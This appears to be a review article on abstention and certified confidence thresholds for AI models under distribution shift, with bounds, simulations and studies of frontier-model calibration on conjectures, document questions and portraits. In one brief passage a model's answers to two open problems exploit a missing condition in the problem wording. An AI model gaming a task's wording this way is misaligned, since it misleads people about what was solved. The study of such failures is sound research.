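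The proof that few errors remain relies on the true rule being in the class and agreeing with every old answer. If the fitted rule answered more than a share ε of the new examples wrongly, the true rule would be one of the rules Rejectron searches for, so the algorithm could not have stopped.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the guarantee provably requires both the new examples and the option to reject. One reason is that an adversary who finds a single error can submit the same query repeatedly. Each copy may look normal, and only their unusual concentration reveals the attack.

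The price in data is high. Let n be the number of old examples and also of new ones, and let D be the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible its rules are. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron's error limit is twice

√(8D ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n,

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a simple class with D = 10, an error limit of 5% takes about two million checked old examples and as many unlabelled new ones. With 1,000 of each, the limit exceeds 100% and promises nothing. A better algorithm could improve the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the sum of errors and rejections cannot, in general, shrink faster than √(D/n). Halving it therefore takes four times as many examples.

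Mistakes in the old answers make the guarantee much weaker. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of examples, errors and rejections can together be unavoidable at a level on the order of 10%. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, also allow the true rule to change. Their limit on wrong answers, as a share of all new examples, is

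b + (a + a₀) / r + ε.

Here a and b are the old and new error rates of the rule with the lowest combined error, a₀ is the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves on old examples, and r is the share of old examples that may be rejected. If a and a₀ are both 0.5% and r is 5%, the middle term alone is 20 percentage points. After a regulator withdraws a drug, no single rule answers both old and new queries about it correctly, so a or b rises. Without outcomes, the hospital cannot measure b.

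Computation is another obstacle. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier algorithms relied on steps that are computationally hard even for simple classes of rules. They gave faster algorithms for classes such as decision trees, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended these to further classes. But the speed depends on the old examples following a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and a hospital's free-text queries do not. It is also hard to name a class of rules that surely contains the right answers to medical questions and is small enough for these bounds to be useful.

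If an abstention has a fixed cost c and an error costs 1, as in Chow's rule, the bounds improve. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, choose abstentions to minimize the worst loss under any rule that fits the old examples. The expected loss per new example is then at most

c × d + 2D log₂(3n) / n,

where d is the total variation distance. With c = 0.2, d = 0.35, D = 10 and 10,000 examples of each kind, the limit is 0.10. Most of that is the cost of abstaining where the distributions differ. The method still needs a known class containing the true rule, and it limits the total cost without fixing a separate target for errors.

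A group missing from the old records, as newborns could be at the hospital, may also get most of the abstentions. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where this would be harmful and recommend collecting more representative data, even if it costs more.

### The least a system must decline

However the hospital chooses its abstentions, a minimum number of them follows from arithmetic. Let μ be the error rate if the system answered everything, and p the share of queries it does answer. To meet the target, wrong answers can make up at most αp of all queries. The remaining errors must be among the declined queries, which make up a share 1 − p. So

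μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With μ at 35% and α at 5%, the system must decline at least 31.6% of queries. If it answered all of 1,000 queries, it would get 350 wrong. If it declines 316 of those 350 and no others, it gives 684 answers, of which 34 are wrong, just under 5%.

This minimum is attainable only if every declined query is one the system would have got wrong. With real scores, the system also withholds some right answers. If 85% of the withheld answers are wrong, it must decline 37.5% of queries to reach the same target, and if only 59% are wrong, it must decline 56%. Zhang and colleagues measured these shares for semantic entropy and average token probability, respectively. A better score reduces the number of right answers withheld, but the system must make fewer errors to go below 31.6% at the same target. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control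 Certify LLM Outputs?*, a 3-billion-parameter model had an average error of 42% at finding names in text, so it had to abstain at least 35.6% of the time to meet a 10% target. For a 72-billion-parameter model with 24% error, the minimum was 15.6%.

The derivation assumes nothing about the shift, but it uses μ, the error rate on the new queries. If a hospital uses last year's μ, it gets the minimum for last year's queries. To estimate the new μ, it needs either checked answers to new queries or an assumption about the shift.

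The same inequality limits what an understaffed hospital can promise. If its clinicians can take only 25% of the queries, the system has to answer the other 75%. If μ is 35%, at least 10% of all queries receive wrong answers, so the selective risk is at least 13.3%.

### Promising low risk and a minimum coverage

Because staffing is limited, operators have a reason to promise a minimum coverage, β, as well as a maximum selective risk. Liu and colleagues prove how much data it takes to certify both promises under covariate shift. The hospital certifies the risk limit using old records with checked answers, and the minimum coverage using new queries. The new queries need no answers, because the hospital only has to count how many pass the threshold.

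A guarantee needs more records the closer it is to the most the system can achieve. If the system could answer up to 70% of the new queries within the target risk, guaranteeing 60% leaves a slack of 10 percentage points. When the slack is small, the number of records needed grows with its inverse square, so guaranteeing 65% takes about four times as many records as guaranteeing 60%. In a simulation, the measured exponent on the slack was −2.002.

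What can be guaranteed also depends on what the hospital knows about the weights. If it knows only that no weight exceeds some maximum, no number of old records and new queries is enough for a guarantee in general. Liu and colleagues prove this for a promise to answer half the queries with at most half the answers wrong. For any amount of data, there is some shift within the limit under which every valid procedure has at least a 50% chance of issuing no certificate, even though the system could safely answer 75% of queries. This happens even when the maximum weight is 2.

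To get around this, they assume that the weights are constant within groups of queries that the operator fixes in advance. The procedure estimates each group's weight as its share of new queries divided by its share of old ones. It then issues a certificate only if the upper bound on risk, including a margin for errors in the weights, is no higher than promised and the lower bound on coverage is no lower than promised.

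Liu and colleagues compared this procedure with one that uses the true weights and with several methods that do not offer both guarantees. They used 1,024 synthetic settings and ran most of them 1,000 times.

| Method | Settings with certificates | Settings with significantly too many broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with a margin for error | 8 | 0 |
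| Plug-in estimates, no guarantee | 1,024 | 662 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Risk control without a coverage promise | 112 | 108 |

Neither formal procedure violated its guarantee in any run, but the one a hospital could use, which relies on estimated weights, almost never issued a certificate. In one setting, the procedure with known weights always certified once it had 16,384 records, while the one with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. Using more groups made certification even harder. With 1,048,576 records, the procedure with estimated weights always certified with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with sixteen.

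Some of this loss may be avoidable. The two procedures differ in more than whether they know the weights, and Liu and colleagues have not proved that every method that estimates the weights must lose as much. The failures of weighted conformal prediction also need careful interpretation, because that method was not designed to limit selective risk.

The assumption about groups matters as much as the amount of data. If "infant doses" is one group and the new queries within it shift towards premature babies, the group's average weight does not reflect the change. In a simulation with shifts within groups like this, the procedure certified guarantees that the system then failed to meet, and the data it used could not have revealed the problem.

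Liu and colleagues also tested a real transfer, from questions about Wikipedia articles (the SQuAD dataset) to questions about news stories (NewsQA). The promise was to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The procedure issued no certificate in any of 1,000 runs each with Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These refusals could have reflected excess caution, but the researchers used the right answers to estimate that, with 10% of answers wrong, Llama could have answered only 5% of questions and DeepSeek 21%. More data would therefore not have helped either model meet the promise. The plug-in method certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, even though 27.8% of its answers were wrong.

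### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

If the right answers arrive soon after the predictions, an operator can do without assumptions about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the conformal cut-off after every outcome. They keep the target α fixed and use a working level, αₜ, to build the prediction set for query t. If the set misses the right answer, errₜ is 1; otherwise it is 0. The next level is

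αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working level and makes the next set larger, while a hit raises it slightly. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Over T queries, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof adds up the updates to the working level. The level can never fall below −γ, because once it is negative the set contains every answer and a miss is impossible. It also cannot rise above 1 + γ. Because the level stays within these limits, the total number of misses cannot drift far from the target, even if an adversary picks the queries.

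The bound on this average can stay loose for a long time. With the values above and a starting level of 10%, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 outcomes, the share of misses could still be 18 points from the target, and bringing the bound down to one point takes 18,100 outcomes. A larger step size reduces the number of outcomes needed but makes the cut-off vary more from query to query.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than ordinary conformal coverage because it holds only on average over the stream. The method also makes its sets larger only after a miss. If a sudden shift makes 40% of sets miss and the miss rate stays that high, lowering the working level from 10% to 5% takes about 33 queries. About 13 of those would be misses, which may already be too many for questions about overdoses.

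Abstention makes updating harder, because each update depends on whether the prediction was right. If a query goes to a clinician, the hospital can use the clinician's answer, but somebody must also check the answers the system gives directly. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* uses a variant that counts every abstention as zero error. Like conformal risk control, this limits wrong answers as a share of all queries, not of the answers given. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies how to adapt when the system receives only partial feedback. None of these methods can adapt without any feedback.

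The hospital still has no checked answers about overdoses of the new drug in newborns. It can assume that these queries resemble a group for which it does have records, and accept an error rate that it cannot verify. Or it can pay a pharmacist to check the model's answers until there are enough to certify a threshold. Until it does one of these, it can keep its promise for these queries only by sending them all to a clinician.

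## Experiments that move a threshold to new data

Researchers can measure how a shift in the data affects a threshold by choosing the threshold on one dataset and counting errors on another. The threshold may fail on the new data because the scores have lost their calibration, which a stricter threshold would correct for. It may also fail because the scores no longer rank right answers above wrong ones, and then moving the threshold helps little unless the system stops answering almost entirely.

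In an early test in 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang gave a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions to a model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles. The model could answer 48% of the mix at 80% accuracy when it abstained based on its own probabilities, and 56% when it abstained based on a classifier trained to predict its errors.

### How far abstention falls short of the ideal

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model with an ideal version of it that withholds every wrong answer before any right one. If the model is right on a fraction *a* of all inputs, the ideal version is 100% accurate up to coverage *a*, and its accuracy is *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time could ideally answer half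 its inputs without an error. If it is 93% accurate at that coverage, the gap is 7 points.

They measured the gap on two sets of images. CIFAR-10C contains small photographs of animals and vehicles with 15 kinds of corruption at increasing severity. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides, and a model trained to find cancer in them is tested on slides from a different hospital. The gap widened under both shifts, and for the photographs it grew with the severity of the corruption.

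Some of the widening may come from the model making more errors on the new images, even if the scores rank those errors no worse than before. The ideal already allows for the lower accuracy, but a less accurate model has more errors to misrank. Abstaining at random leaves a gap of at most 5 points if the model is 95% accurate, and of up to 40 points if it is 60% accurate.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the gap averaged over all coverage levels was 11 points. It was 2 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 32 on the noisiest quarter, where people and models disagreed most about the answer. Random scores give an average gap of at most 37 points at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions, using the model's confidence scores closed no more than about a seventh of the gap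 that random scores would leave. If the questions are ambiguous, a better confidence score may not help much.

On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories, rescaling the model's probabilities greatly improved their calibration but hardly narrowed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks did narrow it, because averaging can change the order of the answers.

These experiments compare accuracy at equal coverage. An operator has to set a threshold before the shift, and both coverage and accuracy can change after it.

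### A certified threshold on nine shifted datasets

*SHIFT-JEV* tests thresholds fixed in advance for language models that choose from a list of options. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four familiar tasks: sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, and answering school science questions. They certified thresholds by fixed-sequence testing on records from these tasks and from two others that stood in for future shifts. Then they applied the thresholds to nine shifted datasets, some with new tasks and others with altered versions of familiar ones. With three training runs per model, each model was tested 27 times.

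They compared two confidence scores. One was the maximum probability, which the model gives to the option it chooses. The other was a learned score from a small statistical model trained to predict errors using the maximum probability, its lead over the second-best option's probability, the spread of probability across the options and the number of options. The table gives the number of tests, out of 27, in which selective risk exceeded the target.

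| Target risk | 0.6B, maximum probability | 0.6B, learned score | 4B, maximum probability | 4B, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 10% | 15 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 18 | 13 | 9 | 4 |

At the 10% target, the smaller model's selective risk averaged 16.0% with the maximum probability and 6.4% with the learned score. Coverage was fairly similar, at 43% and 38%.

The 27 tests are not independent, because the three runs share their test questions. Each run had violations on five of the nine datasets, for a total of 15. Some violations would occur without any shift, because each certificate allows a 10% chance of a threshold that is too lax and error rates measured on a few hundred questions vary by chance. Chance could almost entirely explain three or five violations, but not 15.

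The learned score had an advantage because a given value corresponded to a more consistent error rate across datasets. Within each dataset, the learned score and the maximum probability ranked the answers about equally well. Averaged over the shifted datasets, the area under the smaller model's risk–coverage curve was 0.229 with the maximum probability and 0.228 with the learned score. For the larger model, the maximum probability was slightly better, at 0.090 against 0.096.

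*SHIFT-JEV* suggests that the number of options may explain this. When the top option has a probability of 0.6, the runner-up has 0.4 if there are two options, but might have only 0.05 if there are 77. The maximum probability is the same in both cases, and only the learned score takes the other information into account.

Poor calibration on new data can also make a system too cautious. The CLINC150 dataset contains requests to a digital assistant, half of them outside the listed categories. The larger model was right on 86% of the requests, but in one run the threshold on the learned score withheld every answer. The researchers then trained the model further on new tasks, including this one, but it still answered nothing until they replaced the old threshold with one certified on 160 checked answers from this task. It then answered 68% of the requests, and 3.4% of those answers were wrong.

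### Confident answers that were wrong

On two of the unfamiliar tasks, the smaller model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones too poorly for any threshold to fix. The tasks were Banking77, which has 77 categories of customer message, and a set of financial tweets with 20 topics. Even the 5% of answers in which the model was most confident were wrong 30–60% of the time. Low accuracy alone does not explain this. The model was right on 19% of the banking messages, so if its scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered about 21% of the messages while meeting a 10% error target.

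The number of options had a large effect. When the same model chose from only five categories for each banking message, it was right 81% of the time and the area under its risk–coverage curve was about 0.05. With all 77 categories, it was right 19% of the time and the area was 0.69.

In the run for which the researchers report coverage by dataset, neither model answered any questions on these two tasks, so the threshold on the learned score still prevented errors. More errors got through on MMLU, whose questions look much like the familiar science questions. At a 10% target, the smaller model answered 18% of the MMLU questions and got 27% of those wrong, while the larger model answered 67% and got 16% of those wrong.

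In another test, the researchers removed the right option from the list, so every answer was wrong. With the learned score and a 10% target, the smaller model still answered 64% of the questions and the larger one 83%. The text of each question was unchanged, so a check for unusual text would not have flagged any. A hospital could have the same problem if its model chose from a list of drugs compiled before the right one came onto the market.

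Unfamiliar text was a poor sign of error. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models made confident errors on some exam questions that looked ordinary. The researchers measured how far each input lay from the familiar data in the model's internal representation. A score based on this distance alone gave wrong answers a higher risk than right ones 54% of the time for the smaller model and 50% for the larger, where chance is 50%. Adding the distance to the full SHIFT-JEV score raised total violations across the three targets from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger.

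The distance was more useful for detecting changes in a whole stream of queries. It detected 97–98% of complete switches to a new task but missed almost every change in how often each category occurred. A test on the model's predicted categories detected 95% of these frequency changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger.

### What a 5% target costs

At a 5% target, thresholds certified only on the four familiar tasks let the smaller model answer none of the shifted questions and the larger model answer 1.4% of them. In five of the six runs, the full SHIFT-JEV method also withheld every answer on the familiar tasks, so shift was not the main reason the models answered so little.

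Each certificate used only 400 checked answers, and a candidate threshold let through between 60 and 350 of them. With so few answers, a threshold could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2–3%. In four runs, no threshold had an error rate that low. In another, testing stopped when the strictest threshold failed, although later ones would have passed. Finding no violations at this target is therefore weak evidence of safety.

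A more cautious rule worked better at the 10% target. The researchers certified one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the two stand-in tasks, then applied the stricter one to every query. With the full SHIFT-JEV score, this gave 3 violations for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. The larger model answered 53% of the shifted questions under this rule, instead of 60%. The researchers found the rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new shifts.

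### From one dataset to another

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Varun Kotte certified thresholds for six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on tasks such as answering factual questions and finding names in text. As a control, Kotte tested the certified thresholds on data from the same dataset as the calibration data, and they almost never missed their target. Over five random splits, the method that certified the most thresholds had one violation in 409.

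Milder shifts caused many more violations. In one test, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of a dataset and tested on the rest, so that the two parts differed in publication date, source or subject. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases (60%). Adjusting the threshold online, with a form of adaptive conformal inference, reduced this to 1 case (4%). In another test, difficult examples became up to three times as common. Violations rose from 8% to 56% of cases with fixed thresholds but stayed below 12% with online adjustment.

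Thresholds did much worse when moved to a different dataset. The 16 transfers at a 10% target went from news reports to social media, from news reports to Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to questions typed into Google (the Natural Questions dataset). Fixed thresholds failed in 14 of them, typically with about half of the answers wrong. Online adjustment also failed in 14, at each of seven step sizes. In the few successes, the model answered nothing or almost nothing.

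Between the trivia and Google questions, the scores remained about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their level no longer indicated how many answers were wrong. Averaged over models, confidence was 81% on both datasets, while the error rate was 44% on the trivia questions and 80% on the Google ones. When the score was agreement among repeated samples, a right answer outscored a wrong one 82% of the time on trivia and 81% of the time on Google questions.

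Even a correctly placed threshold would not have made this transfer work. Kotte also calibrated directly on Google questions and could not certify any threshold, even at a 20% target. Because 80% of the answers were wrong, any system would have to abstain on at least 78% of the questions to meet a 10% target.

The online rule also has a problem. The update as printed lowers the threshold after an error, so the system answers more queries. The transfer results fit this reading, since in eight of the 16 the adjusted system answered at least 90% of queries, with an error rate close to the model's overall rate.

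Correcting the direction would not have met the target either, because the rule limits wrong answers as a share of all queries, not of the answers given. The apparent repair of milder shifts is more doubtful. Under the rule as printed, a system that starts out cautious becomes more cautious each time it abstains, so some of the fall from 60% to 4% may have come from answering fewer queries.

Kotte also tested a monitor that withholds answers until there is enough evidence that the error rate is low. It had no violations in the same 16 transfers, and it answered 65–97% of queries on datasets where the target was achievable. But it requires feedback on whether the model was right on every query, including those it declined. Kotte proves that a system that receives outcomes only for the queries it answers cannot guarantee the target under every possible shift, because it has no outcomes for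 the new queries until it answers some, and those first answers may be wrong.

### Certifying a threshold during use

A similar method for models in use comes from Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*. They assume an automatic checker that marks every output right or wrong, even if the system then withholds it. The method keeps an evidence total, starting at 1, for each of 15 candidate thresholds. If an output passes a threshold, a right answer multiplies that threshold's total by

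1 + λα,

and a wrong answer multiplies it by

1 − λ(1 − α).

λ is a bet that grows as the record improves. The method certifies a threshold once its total reaches 150 (the number of thresholds divided by the permitted failure probability of 10%). It then uses the most permissive certified threshold, or answers no queries if none is certified.

Certification takes many checked answers when the target is strict. The betting formula caps λ at α/(1 − α)², so at a 20% target a right answer multiplies the total by at most 1.06, and certification takes at least about 80 right answers. At a 5% target the multiplier is at most 1.003, and certification takes about 1,800 right answers, even if the model never makes a mistake.

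Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 16 arrangements of questions, most designed to be difficult, such as easy questions first and hard ones later. Twelve used medical exam questions and four used school mathematics. The method never exceeded its target in 160 runs, but it answered nothing in nine of the 16 arrangements, which contradicts the abstract's description of it as "non-refusing" on every arrangement. A fixed threshold certified beforehand allowed no answers in ten arrangements and exceeded the target in four of the other six, with a selective risk of up to 31.8%.

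Strict error targets explain most of the cases in which the method answered no questions. The model was wrong on 31.5% of the medical questions, and with an error target of 5% or 10%, the method also answered none of them when they arrived in random order. Eight of the 16 arrangements used those questions with those targets.

The test was also milder than it sounds. All 16 arrangements reorder two existing test sets, so no questions come from a new source, and three of the arrangements are random orders. The study's standard settings count violations only after the first 500 released answers, so they would miss a cluster of early errors. The guarantee for released answers assumes that a certified threshold stays safe or that its risk changes only within known limits. A sudden shift could violate that assumption.

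Few hospitals have an automatic checker for free-text medical advice, so Khosravi and Huo also tested their method with only some of the outputs checked, using mathematics problems and a target error rate of 40%. When they checked every output, the first certificate came after 70 problems on average, and the running error rate exceeded the target in 1 of 20 runs. When they checked a tenth of the outputs, the first certificate came after 705 problems, and the running error rate exceeded the target in 6 of 20 runs. The final error rate was still below 40% on average.

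### Shifts that did little harm

Thresholds held under some shifts. *SHIFT-JEV* made some kinds of news story up to 100 times rarer than others. With the learned score and a 10% error target, the smaller model answered 87–89% of the stories and was wrong on 5–7% of those. News sorting was easier than the average familiar task, so accuracy could fall somewhat without missing the target. The error rate also covers all categories together, so it could mask a high error rate in a category that had become rare.

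Reordering the options, rewording them or adding a near-duplicate hardly worsened the larger model's selective risk, which stayed between 4% and 7%. Rewording the options raised the smaller model's selective risk to 10.2%, just over the target.

The maximum probability also worked well for some models. Without fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had no violations at a 10% target and answered 53% of the shifted questions. Phi-4-mini, from a different model family, also had no violations. At that target, the full SHIFT-JEV method, which uses additional signals, could not certify any threshold for the Qwen models without fine-tuning. The best score for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, or for the same model after further training.

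A fixed threshold can even keep meeting its error target after the model changes. Khosravi and Huo kept a previously certified threshold fixed while they trained five models further between batches of questions. The error rate never exceeded the target in 100 runs, and the models answered 6–62% of the questions. However, the questions all came from the same source, and the targets were lenient, at 15–40%. One model had an overall error rate of 28.5% and a target of 30%, so it could have answered every question and still met the target.

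Better scores can also improve ranking under shift. Heng and Soh's *Know When to Abstain* (ICLR 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, which implies that the best score compares an input's probability among the inputs the model gets right with its probability among those it gets wrong. Scores built to approximate the ratio of these probabilities outperformed existing ones on shifted image and language tasks. This is evidence of better ranking, but an operator would still have to set the threshold.

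In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) train a second network to reject inputs on which the model's predicted probability is unreliable, using artificially altered training data to imitate future shifts. In tests on images and on lung cancer risk, the probabilities on the remaining inputs were better calibrated. The filter can still accept an answer the model gives a 60% probability of being right, as long as such answers are right about 60% of the time, so it does not by itself keep errors below a target. Its success also depends on how closely the artificial changes resemble the real ones.

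### Small models and short answers

The language models in these experiments are small and open, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. They often fail on the new data simply because they lack the facts needed to answer. In Kotte's tests, going from 3 to 72 billion parameters cut the error rate on trivia questions from 55% to 27%, but on Google questions only from 84% to 70%.

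In *SHIFT-JEV*, the larger model had fewer violations overall, but it was more likely to answer when none of the options was right. It also answered far more of the MMLU questions than the smaller model, so although its selective risk was lower, its wrong answers came to about 11% of all the questions, compared with the smaller model's 5%.

Most of the tasks are multiple choice, and the rest have short answers that a program can check. The learned score in *SHIFT-JEV* uses the number of answer options, but a free-text question about a drug dose has none. The shift tests also used target error rates of 5% or more, and at 5% the systems often answered no questions. A hospital would want an error rate nearer 1% for questions about blood thinners.

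## How well frontier models judge their own answers on unfamiliar questions

Small models often fail on new data because they lack the facts. The leading models have far more knowledge, but tests in 2026 still found large gaps between some models' stated confidence and their accuracy, and these gaps varied widely from task to task. Even a model that is usually more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones may not abstain when told to.

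### Predicting success on open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems are among the least familiar questions a model can face. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved spaces using differential equations. The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and estimate its chance on each. It then worked on all of them for almost three weeks, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself as researchers and reviewers.

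An open problem has no answer key, so the researchers required every solution to be a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean can't check whether a proof addresses the intended problem, so one model translated each formal statement back into English and another compared it with the original. Some of the harder proofs assume a few geometric facts because Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet contain them.

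The researchers dropped 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its estimates, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and the model's answers to the other two exploited a missing condition in the wording. On the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). If the estimates had been accurate, it would have solved about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
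|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The estimates were still somewhat informative. A solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 91%, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the solved problems were closely linked. The ranking would help a mathematician decide what to try first, but it would not make an abstention threshold reliable. With a threshold of 80%, the model would have attempted nine problems and failed on six.

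The model made these forecasts before starting work, however, and it was much better at recognizing whether it had finished. It produced answers to 11 problems that were open when it made its estimates. All 11 were correct for the problem as worded, and nine settled the intended problem. On the other problems it reported only partial progress. Khaitan and colleagues accepted a solution only after a separate copy of the model had checked it, so these results reflect the model together with a reviewer. Hospitals have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for verifying an answer about a dose.

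The model also chose its own problems, and a search for problems that look solvable may collect the ones whose difficulty it most underestimates. The gap might therefore be smaller on problems that somebody else picked. Self-selection alone would not make a calibrated model look overconfident, since it would still solve 60% of the problems to which it gave a 60% chance. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for something close to a full proof. It gave its only 90% estimate to a problem that it reduced to a set of inequalities but then could not prove.

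### Answers from a folder of documents

In ordinary office work, a model has to judge its own finished answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented archive of financial documents. A typical question required the model to find which version of a fund's rules applied on a certain date and then what that version permitted. Each model answered every question three times with only the necessary documents and three times with the whole archive, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

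When given only the necessary documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, and its average confidence in them, 94.5%, was much closer to its accuracy of 94.8%. It was overconfident just below 90%, where 20 answers had an average confidence of 86% and 65% were right.

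With a confidence threshold of 0.9, GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered every question and got 17% wrong. Fable 5 would have answered 79% and got 5% of those wrong. With the whole archive in the folder, Fable 5 would have answered 69% at the same threshold and got 11% of those wrong. Errors rose only from five to nine, which could be chance, but a fixed threshold cannot prevent this kind of increase.

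No model declined a question, but the scoring gave them no reason to. With the whole archive, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. The automatic grader inflated this share by rejecting some right answers written in an unexpected form, and a provisional regrading lowered it to about 50%. Grading errors probably don't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap, because only about 3% of all answers changed from wrong to right when Sánchez extended the list of accepted forms.

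### Tasks on which confidence matched accuracy

Other tests are more informative about the leading models. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. They called a quarter of the questions unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The rest covered arithmetic, physical reasoning and the exact wording of well-known books. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

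One person is a weak baseline, and the published results for that person are slightly inconsistent, since accuracy averages 66% across the four equal categories but the stated total is 70.5%. The mix of questions also makes a good score easier to get. A model that knew every answer in one half of a test, could only guess in the other half, and knew which half was which would score 0.094 without any finer judgement. Recognizing unanswerable questions is useful, but a hospital also needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones among the questions that look answerable.

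Models' confidence quickly came to match their accuracy more closely in a test of detecting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated. Many of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points. Among the five models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. Both were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by about 9 points on average. For most of the June models, this difference was under 2 points.

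A small average gap between confidence and accuracy can hide errors that all go in one direction. Fable 5 detected all 132 AI-generated portraits but also labelled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI-generated. At that error rate, if half the images are real, it is right about 81% of the time when it labels an image AI-generated. If 95% are real, which is closer to what a newspaper's picture desk might see, it is right about 19% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended on the four labelled examples in its prompt. Its accuracy averaged 92% over five other sets of examples but fell to 84.5% with one of them. If its confidence stayed near 93% on that set, that confidence was about 8 points too high.

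Three of these studies tested closely related versions of the same model, which allows a rough comparison. The document test figures are averages over all answers with a stated confidence.

| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 92.9% | 92.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, necessary documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole archive | 97.7% | 78.9% | +19 |
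| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51 |
| Fable 5, portraits | 82.9% | 88.6% | −6 |
| Fable 5, necessary documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2 |
| Fable 5, whole archive | 88.2% | 80.5% | +8 |

The conjecture estimates are forecasts and the others are judgements of finished answers, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, good calibration on one task did not carry over to another. An operator who subtracted 16 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence would roughly correct it on the documents but make the model far too cautious on the portraits.

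### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that have not yet happened, so a model cannot have seen the answers, and every question is eventually settled. In the spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, 173 automated forecasters answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions for comparison. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best AI systems about level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction.

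Matching superforecasters is good evidence of skill, and a forecaster with gaps like those on the conjectures would be unlikely to do it. But an overall score also rewards ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so an equal score doesn't show that a model's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time.

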